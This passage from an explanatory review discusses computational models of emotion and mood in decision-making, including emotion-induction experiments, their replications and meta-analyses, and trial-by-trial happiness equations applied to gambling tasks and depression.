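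This precision has the same role as β in the choice rule of the first section. If one plan scores 1 higher than another, an agent with a precision of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time and an agent with a precision of 2 picks it 88% of the time. In this theory, emotion affects the choice rule, whereas in Eldar and Niv's theory it changes how much the options seem to be worth.

Hesp and colleagues simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm. While the reward stayed in the same arm, the rat's predictions came true, its confidence rose, and it inferred that it was in a positive state. When they moved the reward to the other arm, its predictions failed and it inferred a more negative state. The rat carried this inference into the next trial, so it could lower its confidence without waiting for each new plan to fail.

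Moods fit into the same scheme but change more slowly. In *What Is Mood?* (2018), Clark, Watson and Friston describe emotions as reflecting how certain a person is about the results of acting, and moods as longer-lasting expectations about that certainty. The Slate Star Codex blog post *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains this account with an imaginary entrepreneur whose every company, investment, holiday and date turns out perfectly. The only useful advice for such a person is to do more. Someone for whom nothing works should do less, which is roughly how a depressed person behaves. MAGNETO leads to the same advice, but through average payoffs rather than confidence.

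Most later work on these ideas has also been simulation. In *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024), Pattisapu and colleagues simulated an active inference agent searching for an object. The agent's arousal depended on how uncertain its beliefs were, and its valence was the utility it obtained minus the utility it expected. This difference is a reward prediction error, which Eldar and Niv also used as the input for valence. The researchers judged that the agents' emotions varied in ways that fit common sense, but this is a lenient test because common sense also guided the design.

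Data from people are relevant to the general idea but don't test the equations. Bastien Blain and Robb Rutledge reported in 2020 that happiness during a learning game tracked errors in predicting the probability of winning, which players needed for learning, and not the amount of money won. This is consistent with a theory in which feelings track how well people predict. But these errors were positive for wins and negative for losses, whereas a win and an equally unexpected loss are equally surprising. Free energy distinguishes the two only if the model includes a preference for winning, and its predictions then depend on how strong the modeller makes that preference.

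### Situations that would separate the theories

Reward-based theories of mood agree on how mood responds to an ordinary win or loss, but disagree on how it responds when rewards are good but no longer surprising, and when people learn what could have happened instead.

| Situation | Mood as average prediction error | Integrated Advantage | MAGNETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pay, unchanged for years | Neutral | Neutral | Good |
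| Low pay, rising faster than expected | Good | Good | Poor but improving |
| A small raise, then news that a rejected job pays far more | Good | Bad | Good |

The first row is the hardest to test in a laboratory. During a short game, a player who is winning more on average is usually also winning more than she expected, so her mood should rise whether it tracks average reward or prediction errors. Separating the two requires steady rewards for long enough that expectations catch up. If people's mood ratings then drift back to where they started, prediction errors explain them better. If the ratings stay high, average reward explains them better. Effort does not help distinguish the theories, because a modeller could subtract it from reward in any of them.

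Joffily and Coricelli's theory makes a stranger prediction than any of these. While a dreary job is becoming more predictable, free energy falls and the worker should feel better, unless her model includes a strong expectation of something better.

The theories also disagree about what mood does to learning. Suppose an experimenter puts people in a bad mood with a series of unexpected losses and then gives them a surprisingly large gain from an unfamiliar slot machine. In Eldar and Niv's equations, people with a positive bias perceive the gain as smaller than it is, so they should raise their expectation of the machine by less than people in a neutral mood would. Under Joffily and Coricelli's proposal, the bad mood has raised people's learning rate, so they should raise their expectation by more. Hesp and colleagues also predict an effect on the next choice. Because people in the bad mood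 have lost trust in their plans, they should choose less consistently, even between two machines whose payouts they know well.

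## Experiments that induce an emotion and measure beliefs, goals and choices

Most of the models so far assume that a feeling about one thing can change a decision about another. To test this, psychologists induce a feeling by showing people a film clip, having them write about a memory or playing them music, and then give them a seemingly unrelated task, such as deciding how much a lottery is worth. Other people see a dull film before the same task. Because the films are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups' average decisions must come from the films.

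In the notation of the first section, the film is the event, the decision is the behaviour, and the emotion is the hidden state between them. Experimenters usually ask people how they feel to check that the film induced the intended emotion, a step they call a manipulation check.

### One experiment from start to finish

Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, followed the standard procedure with 186 students in Nottingham. One group watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor, then wrote about how they would feel in his place. A control group watched a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef and wrote about whether it was a suitable wildlife film. A third group watched news reports from the 1990s about BSE, the cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef. The researchers chose the news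 because real events tend to cause several emotions at once, whereas experimenters select film scenes to cause only one.

Everyone then valued two lotteries that paid £12 or nothing. In one, the student drew a disc from a bag of 10 blue and 10 red discs, and in the other, the student did not know the mix of colours. The researchers measured what each lottery was worth to a student with a list of 25 rows, each offering a choice between the lottery and a sure amount that rose from row to row. They took the value from the row where the student switched to the sure amount, and they carried out the student's choice in one randomly chosen row.

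Both the horror film and the news changed the valuations, but only in men. The news had the larger effect, and the effects were larger for the bag with the unknown mix.

The students had also rated 25 emotions from 0 to 8 at the start, and at the end they rated how much the clip and the writing had prompted each one. *The Shining* increased fear, but students who reported more fear did not value the lotteries differently from those who reported less. The valuations were linked to a different emotion, which the film was not meant to cause. For the news, Masters and colleagues found no reliable link between the valuations and any emotion.

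A film could raise average fear and change average choices without the fear causing the change, but researchers often conclude from such results that fear changes risk taking. A scary scene may also make people tense, gloomy or alert, and one of those feelings may change their choices instead.

The lack of a link is only weak evidence against a role for fear, though. Ratings are very noisy, which hides real connections, and the groups were small. With 62 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation and will usually miss much smaller ones. The finding about men rests on about 29 men per group.

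### Beliefs: fear, anger and the odds

In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic risk estimates and preferred safe options, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred risky options. Fear and anger are both negative emotions, so valence alone cannot explain this difference. The estimates of angry people were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

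The appraisal-tendency framework explains the effect of an emotion on later judgments by proposing that the appraisal that produced the emotion stays active. Anger comes with a sense of certainty about what happened and of control over events, while fear comes with neither. The framework therefore predicts that someone who is furious with a neighbour and then considers her own risk of a heart attack will see that risk as predictable and controllable, and so as lower.

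| Emotion | Feels | Certainty and control | Predicted view of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Unpleasant | Low | Pessimistic |
| Anger | Unpleasant | High | Optimistic |
| Happiness | Pleasant | High | Optimistic |
| Hope | Pleasant | Low | Pessimistic |

Some of Lerner and Keltner's experiments compared people who were fearful or angry by temperament, which the first section calls a parameter. Lerner and Keltner also induced the emotions, which tests the state, and found the same pattern. Appraisals of control mediated the effect, meaning that the gap between angry and fearful people shrank once the analysis allowed for how much control they felt. This fits the framework, but people reported their sense of control and their view of the future in the same session, so optimism might have given them the sense of control.

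After the attacks of September 11, 2001, researchers compared the effects of fear and anger in a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear led people to estimate higher risks and plan more precautions, and anger did the opposite. The effects were the same whether the researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it. The emotions also affected estimates of everyday risks, such as catching flu.

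The best check on the original work gave mixed results. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three experiments, which concern temperament, with 780 Americans online. They published their plan before collecting the data. Fearful and angry people again differed in their optimism in general, about good events, and about ambiguous events. They did not differ reliably in their optimism about bad events or in their preference for risky options.

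The failure on bad events is a problem because a theory of fear should work best for dangers. The failure on preferences is a problem for anyone who wants to derive choices from beliefs. In the original study, people chose between a programme certain to save 200 of 600 lives and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Because the odds were stated, optimism had little room to change people's estimates of them.

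Lu and colleagues also added hope, which is pleasant but low in certainty and control, and so should make people as pessimistic as fear does. They found no support for this prediction. A reviewer quoted by Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, pointed out that such a null result is more informative if the researchers also test whether the effect is too small to matter.

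In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez ran experiments with real money in which people wrote about something that made them afraid or angry and then chose between lotteries. The fearful people took fewer risks than the angry ones. But when the uncertainty was about what another person would do, the fearful people took more risks. A model in which fear only makes bad outcomes seem likelier, or safe options more attractive, cannot produce this reversal unless it also represents where the risk comes from. One possible reason for the reversal is that anger is usually directed at people and makes them seem less trustworthy, which would not matter in a lottery.

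### Goals: anxiety and sadness

An emotion can also change a person's goals without changing their estimates of the odds. Suppose someone must choose between a 60% chance of $5 and a 30% chance of $10. Both are worth $3 on average, so a small change in goals can determine which one they choose.

*All Negative Moods Are Not Equal* (Raghunathan and Pham, 1999) reports three experiments that induced anxiety or sadness and then had people choose between gambles or between jobs. Anxious people tended to prefer the low-risk, low-reward option, and sad people the high-risk, high-reward one. Raghunathan and Pham argue that anxiety gives people the goal of reducing uncertainty, while sadness, which usually follows a loss, gives them the goal of replacing what they lost.

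A modeller could represent the effects of both anxiety and sadness through the curvature of utility. The utility of x dollars could be x raised to the power ρ. When ρ is 0.8, a 60% chance of 5 dollars has an expected utility of 2.17 and a 30% chance of 10 dollars has an expected utility of 1.89, so the person chooses the safer option. When ρ is 1.2, the expected utilities are 4.14 and 4.75, so she chooses the riskier one. Anxiety would lower ρ and sadness would raise it, making ρ a state variable.

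As with the fearful gambler in the first section, we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the emotion changed goals or beliefs. Raghunathan and Pham propose that people imagine each option and ask which they would feel better about. In their account, the current emotion determines which anticipated emotion a person looks for, which connects two kinds of emotion from the first section. An anxious person looks for relief and a sad person for comfort.

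### Prices: disgust and sadness

People usually ask more to give up an object than others would give up to get it, a gap known as the endowment effect. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) tested whether emotion changes this gap. The 199 volunteers, aged 16 to 49 (Wall Street Journal, 2004), watched a disgusting, sad or neutral film clip. Some then received an object and said at what prices they would sell it. The others did not own the object and said at what prices they would rather have the money.

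Sellers and choosers each go home with either the object or the money, so a person who cared only about what she ended up with would name the same price in both roles.

| Film | Selling price | Choice price | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Baseline | Baseline | Selling price higher |
| Disgusting | Lower | Lower | None |
| Sad | Lower | Higher | Choice price higher |

Disgust made people value the object less whether or not they owned it, as if they wanted to avoid it. Sadness made owners keener to sell and non-owners keener to acquire. Lerner, Small and Loewenstein had predicted both effects, reasoning that disgust comes with the goal of getting rid of things and sadness with the goal of changing one's circumstances. Owners can change their circumstances by selling and non-owners by acquiring.

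The sad group's result is hard to explain without a goal that depends on the person's present position, which a formula based only on final outcomes leaves out. If sadness only made the world look worse, choosers and owners would both set lower prices. If it made people crave rewards, as Raghunathan and Pham's account suggests, both would value the object more. But with 199 people in six groups, or about 33 in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

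### Sexual arousal, and predictions made without it

Visceral factors such as sexual arousal should have larger effects than the mild feelings that film clips cause. Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Decision Making*, asked 35 male students to answer questions privately on a laptop, some in their ordinary state and some while sexually aroused. The questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 100, covered what the students found appealing, what they would do to get sex, and whether they would take risks with their health.

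Arousal changed nearly every measure. Men's average willingness to tell a woman they loved her, whether or not it was true, to improve their chances of sex rose from 30 to 51. Their average intention to always use a condom with a new partner of unknown sexual history fell from 88 to 69.

The men who were not aroused were asked how they would behave when aroused, so a man who could predict his own behavior accurately would have given the same answer in either state. The difference between the aroused and unaroused answers therefore measures an error in prediction as well as an effect of arousal, and it is in the direction projection bias implies.

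All the answers were hypothetical, and 35 is a small sample. *Love on the Brain* replicated the experiment with 91 men and women and found that arousal affected sexual decisions less than in the original. People who were more impulsive by temperament also reported riskier decisions.

### After the anger has gone

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Petit (2009), in *Emotions et décision économique dans le jeu de l'ultimatum*, found that people who had watched clips that caused anger or indignation rejected more unfair offers than people who had watched joyful clips.

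In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely (2009) made some students angry and others happy, had them respond to an unfair offer, and then had them play more games. The groups still differed in the later games, and the angry students finished the study with an average of $12.50, compared with $14.30 for the happy students.

If the anger had a forgetting factor of 0.8 per minute, about 1% of it would remain after 20 minutes. Either anger fades much more slowly than that, or something other than anger made the effect last. Andrade and Ariely favour two explanations that don't require lasting anger. People may remember what they did, conclude that they are the sort of person who insists on fairness, and act consistently with that. Or they may assume that others would act as they did, and so expect a stingy offer to fail.

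The dictator game helps separate these explanations. One player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split, so the divider need not consider what the other would accept. Students who had been angry kept $7 for themselves, and those who had been happy kept $8. This tentatively favours consistency (p = 0.08). It also counts against lingering anger, since people who were still angry would probably have kept more.

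To represent this, the response equation needs one more input:

behaviour(t) = G( state(t), options(t), behaviour(t−1) )

An emotion's effect can outlast the emotion, because the person remembers the choice she made while feeling it, and that memory is a second state that fades at its own rate. A lasting emotion should influence a late decision whether or not the person made an early one, whereas consistency with an early decision can do so only if she made one.

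### What the pooled results are worth

Single experiments of this size can easily mislead, so several researchers have combined their results. A 2020 meta-analysis of fear and anxiety pooled 136 effects from 68 samples and 9,544 people. Fear was associated with more cautious choices and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. If half of all people were afraid and half of all choices were cautious, this correlation would mean that 61% of the frightened people chose cautiously, compared with 39% of the others.

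That average includes patients with anxiety disorders and people who are fearful by nature, as well as people frightened by an experimenter, and the effects varied widely between studies.

In *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk* (2022), Bartholomeyczik and colleagues combined 28 studies, all of them experiments that induced emotions. They concluded that emotions affect risky decisions in ways that depend on appraisals other than valence, as Lerner and Keltner had proposed. They found no evidence that the effects depended on whether the choices had financial consequences or how the researchers framed them, but they caution that the small samples and the variation between studies may have hidden such differences.

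Marini (2023), in *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab*, coded 114 effects from 26 articles and concluded instead that real monetary stakes make people more susceptible to emotions. The two reviews draw on largely the same experiments, so their disagreement shows how little can be concluded from them.

Sex is another possible source of variation. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) presented new experiments and a meta-analysis in which anger's effect on risk taking differed between men and women. Masters and colleagues found their effects only in men. Some results fit no account well. In *Effects of multiple discrete emotions on risk-taking propensity* (2022), Matsumoto and Wilson induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness in 307 people, and all five emotions raised risk taking above the neutral level. An appraisal theory predicts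 that fear and anger have different effects on risk taking, and a valence theory predicts the same of happiness and sadness.

Pooling studies does not help if those that found no effect were never published. Suppose an emotion shifts choices by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a study with groups of 30, a difference must exceed about half a standard deviation to count as significant by the usual convention. If journals publish only the significant results, the published average will be at least five times the true effect, however many studies are pooled.

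*Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), by Anna Dreber and others, tested whether induced emotions change how much risk people take. The researchers fixed a detailed analysis plan in advance and recruited 7,000 people online. Five groups watched clips meant to induce calm, happiness, fear and anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, and then did a risk task that paid real money. A sixth, the control group, did the task without watching a clip, and a seventh only rated the clips. According to the ratings, the clips had large effects on the intended emotions, but risk taking did not differ between the positive and negative conditions or between any emotion and the control group.

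With about 1,000 people in each group, this experiment would probably have detected a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation. The average correlation of 0.22 in the 2020 meta-analysis corresponds to a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. If that average applied to film clips and paid gambles, the researchers would almost certainly have detected the effect.

No group felt anger without also feeling sadness and disgust, so the experiment did not test the contrast between fear and anger that Lerner and Keltner started with. The people who rated the clips did not take the risks, so we don't know how afraid the risk takers were by the time they chose.

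### Frightened investors

One induction experiment matters to economists because it could help explain why asset prices swing more than most models predict. Such swings would occur if investors were more cautious in slumps than in booms. But in a real slump people also lose money and hear bad forecasts, so it's hard to tell whether their attitude to risk has changed.

In *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015) had financial professionals think about either a boom or a bust before an investment task. Those who thought about a bust were more afraid and took less risk. In a further experiment, the researchers induced fear directly with the threat of electric shocks, which also reduced risk taking. If markets work this way, falling prices frighten investors, who then sell and push prices lower.

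Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann (2018), in *Countercyclical risk aversion*, repeated the boom and bust procedure with students. It did not affect their investments or cause a systematic emotional reaction. The original result could still hold, because the procedure may only work on people who remember losing a client's money. However, the students' fear also varied for other reasons. If fear reduces risk taking in general, more fearful students should have invested less, but their fear did not predict how much they invested.

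When emotions and markets move together, the market may be causing the emotions. In *Emotions and market activity*, Gotsman, Noussair and Qu used virtual reality videos to induce emotions in people before they traded in a laboratory market. The induced emotions did not change prices, but what happened in the market strongly affected how the traders felt afterwards.

### A before and an after

Nearly all these experiments measure the decision once, soon after the film. Suppose that five minutes after a frightening clip, fear lowers the price people put on a lottery by 50 cents. The effect may have started at a dollar and faded with a forgetting factor of 0.87 per minute, or it may have started at 50 cents and not faded at all. A single measurement can't distinguish these cases, although they predict very different decisions an hour later.

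If an experiment measures the same people more than once, they may repeat their first answer, as Andrade and Ariely's students seem to have done. Using separate groups for each delay avoids this but requires many more people. An experimenter needs about 200 people, half of them in a control group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed, so if the effect halves every five minutes, testing it immediately, after five minutes and after ten takes about 4,100 people in total.

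Van Well, O'Doherty and van Winden (2019), in *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, found that people took more risks once their fear ended. If fear simply faded, people would return to their usual level of caution. A mood that adds up prediction errors can raise risk taking above its usual level, because escaping an expected harm is a pleasant surprise. An experimenter who compared only frightened and calm people could not have distinguished these two explanations, and one who measured risk taking just after the fear ended might have concluded that fear makes people bold.

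Kessler, McClellan and colleagues (2020) tracked the happiness of people watching an American football game in a sports bar. At several commercial breaks, the researchers measured how happy the subjects were and had them make decisions about giving to charity, buying a product, taking risks and trusting someone. Events in the game changed people's happiness, and their choices changed with it in predictable ways. Since nobody in the bar controlled the game, its events worked much like an emotion induction repeated every few minutes. However, the subjects answered the same kinds of question at each break, so remembering their earlier choices may have influenced some of their later ones.

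## Experiments that track mood trial by trial

Kessler and colleagues could ask football fans how they felt only during commercial breaks, and they could not control the game. In a laboratory gambling task, the experimenter sets the odds and prizes and can ask players how they feel every 30 seconds or so, which gives enough ratings to fit a state equation to each person separately.

### The gambling game and its equation

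Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Participants started with £20, and their choices determined their pay. When they gambled, they waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, participants answered the question "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a slider between "very unhappy" and "very happy".

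The researchers fitted this equation to each player's ratings:

happiness(t) = w0 + w1·Σ γ^(t−j)·CR(j) + w2·Σ γ^(t−j)·EV(j) + w3·Σ γ^(t−j)·RPE(j)

Each sum runs over all the trials j from the first to the present one, t.

- w0 is baseline mood, the level around which the ratings move.
- CR(j) is the certain reward, if the player took the sure amount on trial j.
- EV(j) is the expected value of the gamble, if she gambled. With two equally likely outcomes, it is their average.
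- RPE(j) is the reward prediction error, the gamble's result minus its expected value.
- w1, w2 and w3 are the weights, or how strongly each kind of event moves her happiness.
- γ is the forgetting factor.

On any trial, either the certain reward (CR) is zero or the gamble's expected value (EV) and reward prediction error (RPE) are both zero, because the participant can choose only one option. The equation combines three leaky integrators that share one forgetting factor.

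In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, a replication by Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), baseline mood was 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average weights per euro were 14 for certain rewards, 6 for expected value and 15 for prediction errors. For example, a player might choose between a sure €0.15 and a gamble that pays €0.40 or nothing with equal probability, so the gamble's expected value is €0.20.

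| What happens | Certain reward | Expected value | Prediction error | Change in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the €0.15 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | +2.1 |
| She gambles and wins €0.40 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | +4.2 |
| She gambles and gets nothing | 0 | 1.2 | −3.0 | −1.8 |

With a forgetting factor of 0.81, the 4.2 points from the win shrink to 3.4 on the next trial and 1.5 after five.

Expectation raises happiness through EV and lowers it through RPE, from which it is subtracted. With weights of 6 and 15, every euro she expects adds 6 points while she waits and subtracts 15 when the result arrives, a net loss of 9 points for the same result. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that an airline could exploit this. Passengers who hear that there is a 50% chance of a six-hour delay, and then learn that the delay is one hour, should end up happier than if the airline had told them nothing.

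### How well it fitted

The equation explained 47% of the variation in the average player's ratings. All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected value. The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so a win five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a win just now. Players' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not grow with it. Rutledge and colleagues wrote that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, "not how well things are going".

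Prediction errors are calculated partly from rewards, so a mood that responded only to rewards would also correlate with prediction errors. To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a version with 21 people in which half of the gambles ended with the message "outcome added to total" instead of a result. They then gave rewards and expectations separate weights. Larger rewards raised happiness and larger expectations lowered it, as they should if mood responds to prediction errors. When people never learned the result, choosing a gamble with a good expected value also made them happier.

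In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, rose with the same quantities as happiness did and correlated with the rating the player gave afterwards. But a mediation test found no significant effect of events on happiness by way of the striatum. While players considered the happiness question, activity in the right anterior insula, which other studies link to awareness of bodily states and emotions, tracked their answers, but activity in the striatum did not. The striatum and happiness therefore respond to the same events, but the experiment does not show that one affects the other.

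### Phones, partners and a replication

Rutledge and colleagues also ran the game on smartphones, where 18,420 unpaid volunteers each made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. When the researchers divided the volunteers into 92 groups of 200, all three weights were positive in every group, and the prediction error weight exceeded the expected value weight in all but one. Each person's fit is loose, because the equation has five parameters and each person gave only 12 ratings. But the researchers found the same pattern when they fitted a single equation to only the first rating from each volunteer, an analysis that doesn't rely on individual fits.

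In Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, players could also see what a partner received. On average, players were less happy when outcomes were unequal, whether they got more or less than the partner. An equation for happiness in social settings therefore needs at least one more input to account for inequality.

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues independently tested the original equation with 50 people in Belgium, preregistering their main analysis before collecting data. The equation explained 54% of the variation in ratings, all three weights were positive, and prediction errors again had more influence than expected value. The forgetting factor was higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.61. The researchers had kept players' total earnings on screen during the choices, which may have reminded them of earlier results.

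The replication gave weaker evidence that this was the best equation. In a comparison of nine versions, which was not preregistered, the original was best for only 26% of people. A version with rewards but no expectations was best for another 20%, and a version in which each term had its own forgetting factor was best for 18%. Two of the other versions scored slightly better than the original over the whole sample. The replication confirmed the direction and order of the weights, but several other equations describe the same ratings about as well.

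Neuroticism, extraversion and sensitivity to reward or punishment did not correlate significantly with any parameter, though 50 people are too few to reveal weak correlations.

### When the size of the prize does not matter

In the original game, the player knows the odds and has nothing to learn. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 people bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed a random prize for each car but not its chance of winning, which players had to estimate from past races. In a stable version, one car won 80% of the time throughout, and in a volatile version the better car changed every 20 races.

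A player in this game can be surprised in two ways. The probability prediction error is the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus her estimated chance of winning. If she gives her car a 70% chance and it wins, this error is +0.3 whether the prize is 5 points or 40. The reward prediction error is the points she wins minus the points she expected, which is 5 − 3.5 = +1.5 for the smaller prize and 40 − 28 = +12 for the larger one. Only the probability error helps her choose better next time, because the next prize will be random again.

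Happiness followed the probability error. In the best equation, P is the player's estimate of her car's chance and PPE is the probability prediction error:

happiness(t) = w0 + wP·Σ γ^(t−j)·( P(j) − 0.5 ) + wPPE·Σ γ^(t−j)·PPE(j)

The share of variation that each version explained was:

| Inputs to happiness | Stable | Volatile |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and probability prediction error | 0.58 | 0.62 |
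| Expected value and reward prediction error | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Wins and losses, whatever their size | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The bottom row does not fit easily with the paper's title. Players were about as happy as their wins and losses alone would predict. The top and bottom rows are so close because the estimated probability cancels out if wP and wPPE are equal. A win then always adds half of the weight and a loss always subtracts half, however likely either seemed. The fitted weights were 0.74 and 1.32 in the stable version, so expectations made some difference there. In the volatile version they were 0.94 and 1.14, and Blain and Rutledge found no reliable sign that the estimated probability affected happiness after accounting for wins and losses.

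The firmer result is that people's happiness did not depend on the size of the prize. Prize size did affect their choices, since they often bet on the less likely car when its prize made up for the lower chance of winning. But they received £10 for taking part, and winning a race may be more exciting than earning points.

The experiment also tested whether mood forgets past results faster when people learn faster. Players learned about three times as fast in the volatile version, where old results soon become useless. If mood summarized results to help learning, it should also have forgotten them faster there. Instead, it forgot slightly more slowly, with a forgetting factor of 0.63 in the volatile version and 0.59 in the stable one. Theories in which mood serves learning don't require the two speeds to match, but this experiment was a natural place for a match to appear.

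### When early events weigh most

All these equations give the latest events the most influence. Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, proposed instead that people judge each result against everything that has happened since the game began. They kept the leaky sums but changed the expectation:

E(t) = average of all outcomes before trial t

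RPE(t) = outcome(t) − E(t)

mood(t) = baseline + wE·Σ γ^(t−j)·E(j) + wR·Σ γ^(t−j)·RPE(j)

The model has no separate term for the certain reward and no longer uses the gamble's stated odds. Early outcomes gain influence because they enter more of the averages. The first outcome makes up the whole expectation on trial 2, half of it on trial 3 and a third on trial 4, while the fifth outcome first enters on trial 6, when it makes up only a fifth.

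Whether early events dominate depends on the two weights. The table shows how much each outcome contributes to mood on trial 6 if γ is 0.8 and the expectation before the first trial is zero.

| Outcome on trial | Equal weights (wE = wR = 1) | Larger expectation weight (wE = 2, wR = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
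| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the expectation and prediction error weights are equal, expectation cancels out, leaving the ordinary leaky integrator of outcomes. If the expectation weight is larger, the first outcome matters most. In the fits, the expectation weight was significantly larger. Keren and colleagues still warn against the simple conclusion that early events matter more than recent ones, because recent outcomes also affect mood through the prediction errors.

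Each equation was tested by predicting each mood rating from the ones before it, which is a harder test than fitting all the ratings at once. Among 60 people who played a game with random results, the new equation's typical squared error was about 4% lower than the original's. It was 9% lower among 89 people whose game had a good stretch, a bad one and another good one, and 14% lower among 80 people who played a game in which a program adjusted wins and losses to push each player's mood as far up or down as possible. The new equation's error was also lower in 72 adolescents, 43 of whom had a diagnosis of depression.

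The advantage was small where events came at random and larger where they came in long runs. Good and bad stretches are common in life, so the random game may have hidden the effect. But players in the adjusted game may have reacted to the runs in ways that neither equation describes. The equations also didn't allow for a steady change in mood over time, and an average that builds up slowly over a game can partly account for such a change.

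Keren and colleagues also scanned the adolescents. Those whose mood depended more on expectation, as measured by its weight in the new equation, had more activity in the anterior cingulate and ventromedial prefrontal cortex just before they gave a rating. These regions at the front of the brain are involved in regulating mood. The corresponding weight in the older equation did not correlate with activity anywhere. This correlation across people does not show that these regions compute the average.

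### Mood falls with time

Jangraw, Keren and colleagues (2023), in *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks*, found that mood also falls when nothing happens. They asked 28,482 people in 19 groups to rate their mood repeatedly while they rested or did simple, repetitive tasks. After 7.3 minutes of rest, mood had fallen by 13.8%. In *How Hard is Waiting?*, one of the researchers puts the average fall at about 2% per minute.

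Adding the fall to the happiness equation takes one more term:

happiness(t) = the original equation + wT·t

where wT is usually negative. The new term significantly improved the fit. A straight line can only describe a short session, of course, since at 2% per minute a person would reach the bottom of the scale within an hour.

Leaving out a term for time can distort the other terms, as Malamud and colleagues warned about missing inputs in general. In Rutledge and colleagues' experiment, players' earnings rose but their happiness did not. Average ratings fell from 60 to 54, a drop within the range of chance. In their equation, this happens because people adapt to winnings. Boredom could also have cancelled some of the pleasure, and the two explanations are hard to separate when earnings and time rise together.

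Jangraw and colleagues also found that the slope of the drift was inversely related to people's sensitivity to reward. The time term and the reward weights are therefore not independent, so omitting one from an analysis may bias the estimate of the other.

Falling happiness ratings may reflect a decline in arousal rather than in pleasantness. In *Emotions and individual differences shape human foraging under threat*, people rated their excitement and stress during a long task, and both ratings declined in samples of 365 and 698. If mood had simply worsened, stress should have risen. The researchers interpret the result as an effect of time on arousal. A single happiness slider cannot distinguish people who are becoming less happy from those who are becoming less aroused.

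### Depression and anxiety

If depression blunts emotional responses, depressed players should have smaller weights. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested this with 54 depressed people and 20 others in the laboratory, and with 1,833 phone users who had filled in a depression questionnaire. The weight on prediction errors was not smaller in depressed people, and the forgetting factor did not differ. Among the phone users, the weight on prediction errors rose very slightly with symptom severity.

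Baseline mood correlated with depression severity at −0.54 in the laboratory and −0.30 on phones. In these fits, depressed people's mood responds to wins and losses about as much as anyone else's, but around a lower baseline. Brain scans of 32 depressed people and 20 others during a separate game showed no reduction in the striatum's response to prediction errors in the depressed group. Neither game required learning, whereas earlier studies that found a weaker response had used learning tasks.

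Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, suspected that depression weakens the response to surprises, anxiety strengthens it, and the two effects had cancelled out. People with many depressive symptoms usually have many anxious ones too, and in these data the two scores correlated at 0.75. A depression score alone would then show neither effect.

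The researchers split the answers to 128 questionnaire items into a part shared by depression and anxiety, a part specific to depression and a part specific to anxiety. Of the 2,043 participants, 901 only filled in questionnaires. The other 1,142 also played the gambling game. The equation included the term for time.

| Part of the symptoms | Parameter that differed | Volunteers (1,026) | Patients (116) |
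|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both | Baseline mood | Lower | Lower |
| Specific to depression | Weight on prediction errors | Smaller | Smaller |
| Specific to anxiety | Weight on prediction errors | Larger | No reliable difference |

The depression result appeared separately in all three groups of volunteers and in the patients, but the relation is weak. The correlation in patients was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between them. For anxiety the correlation was about 0.08, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a study would need 1,226 people to detect it reliably.

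A small weight on prediction errors could also mean that someone barely moves the slider. Wang and colleagues found no support for this explanation in further analyses. In two public data sets, they checked that risk preferences did not explain the pattern. They also report that the weight statistically accounts for the link between depression and flatter mood, but this adds little because the weight and the flatness both come from the same slider ratings.

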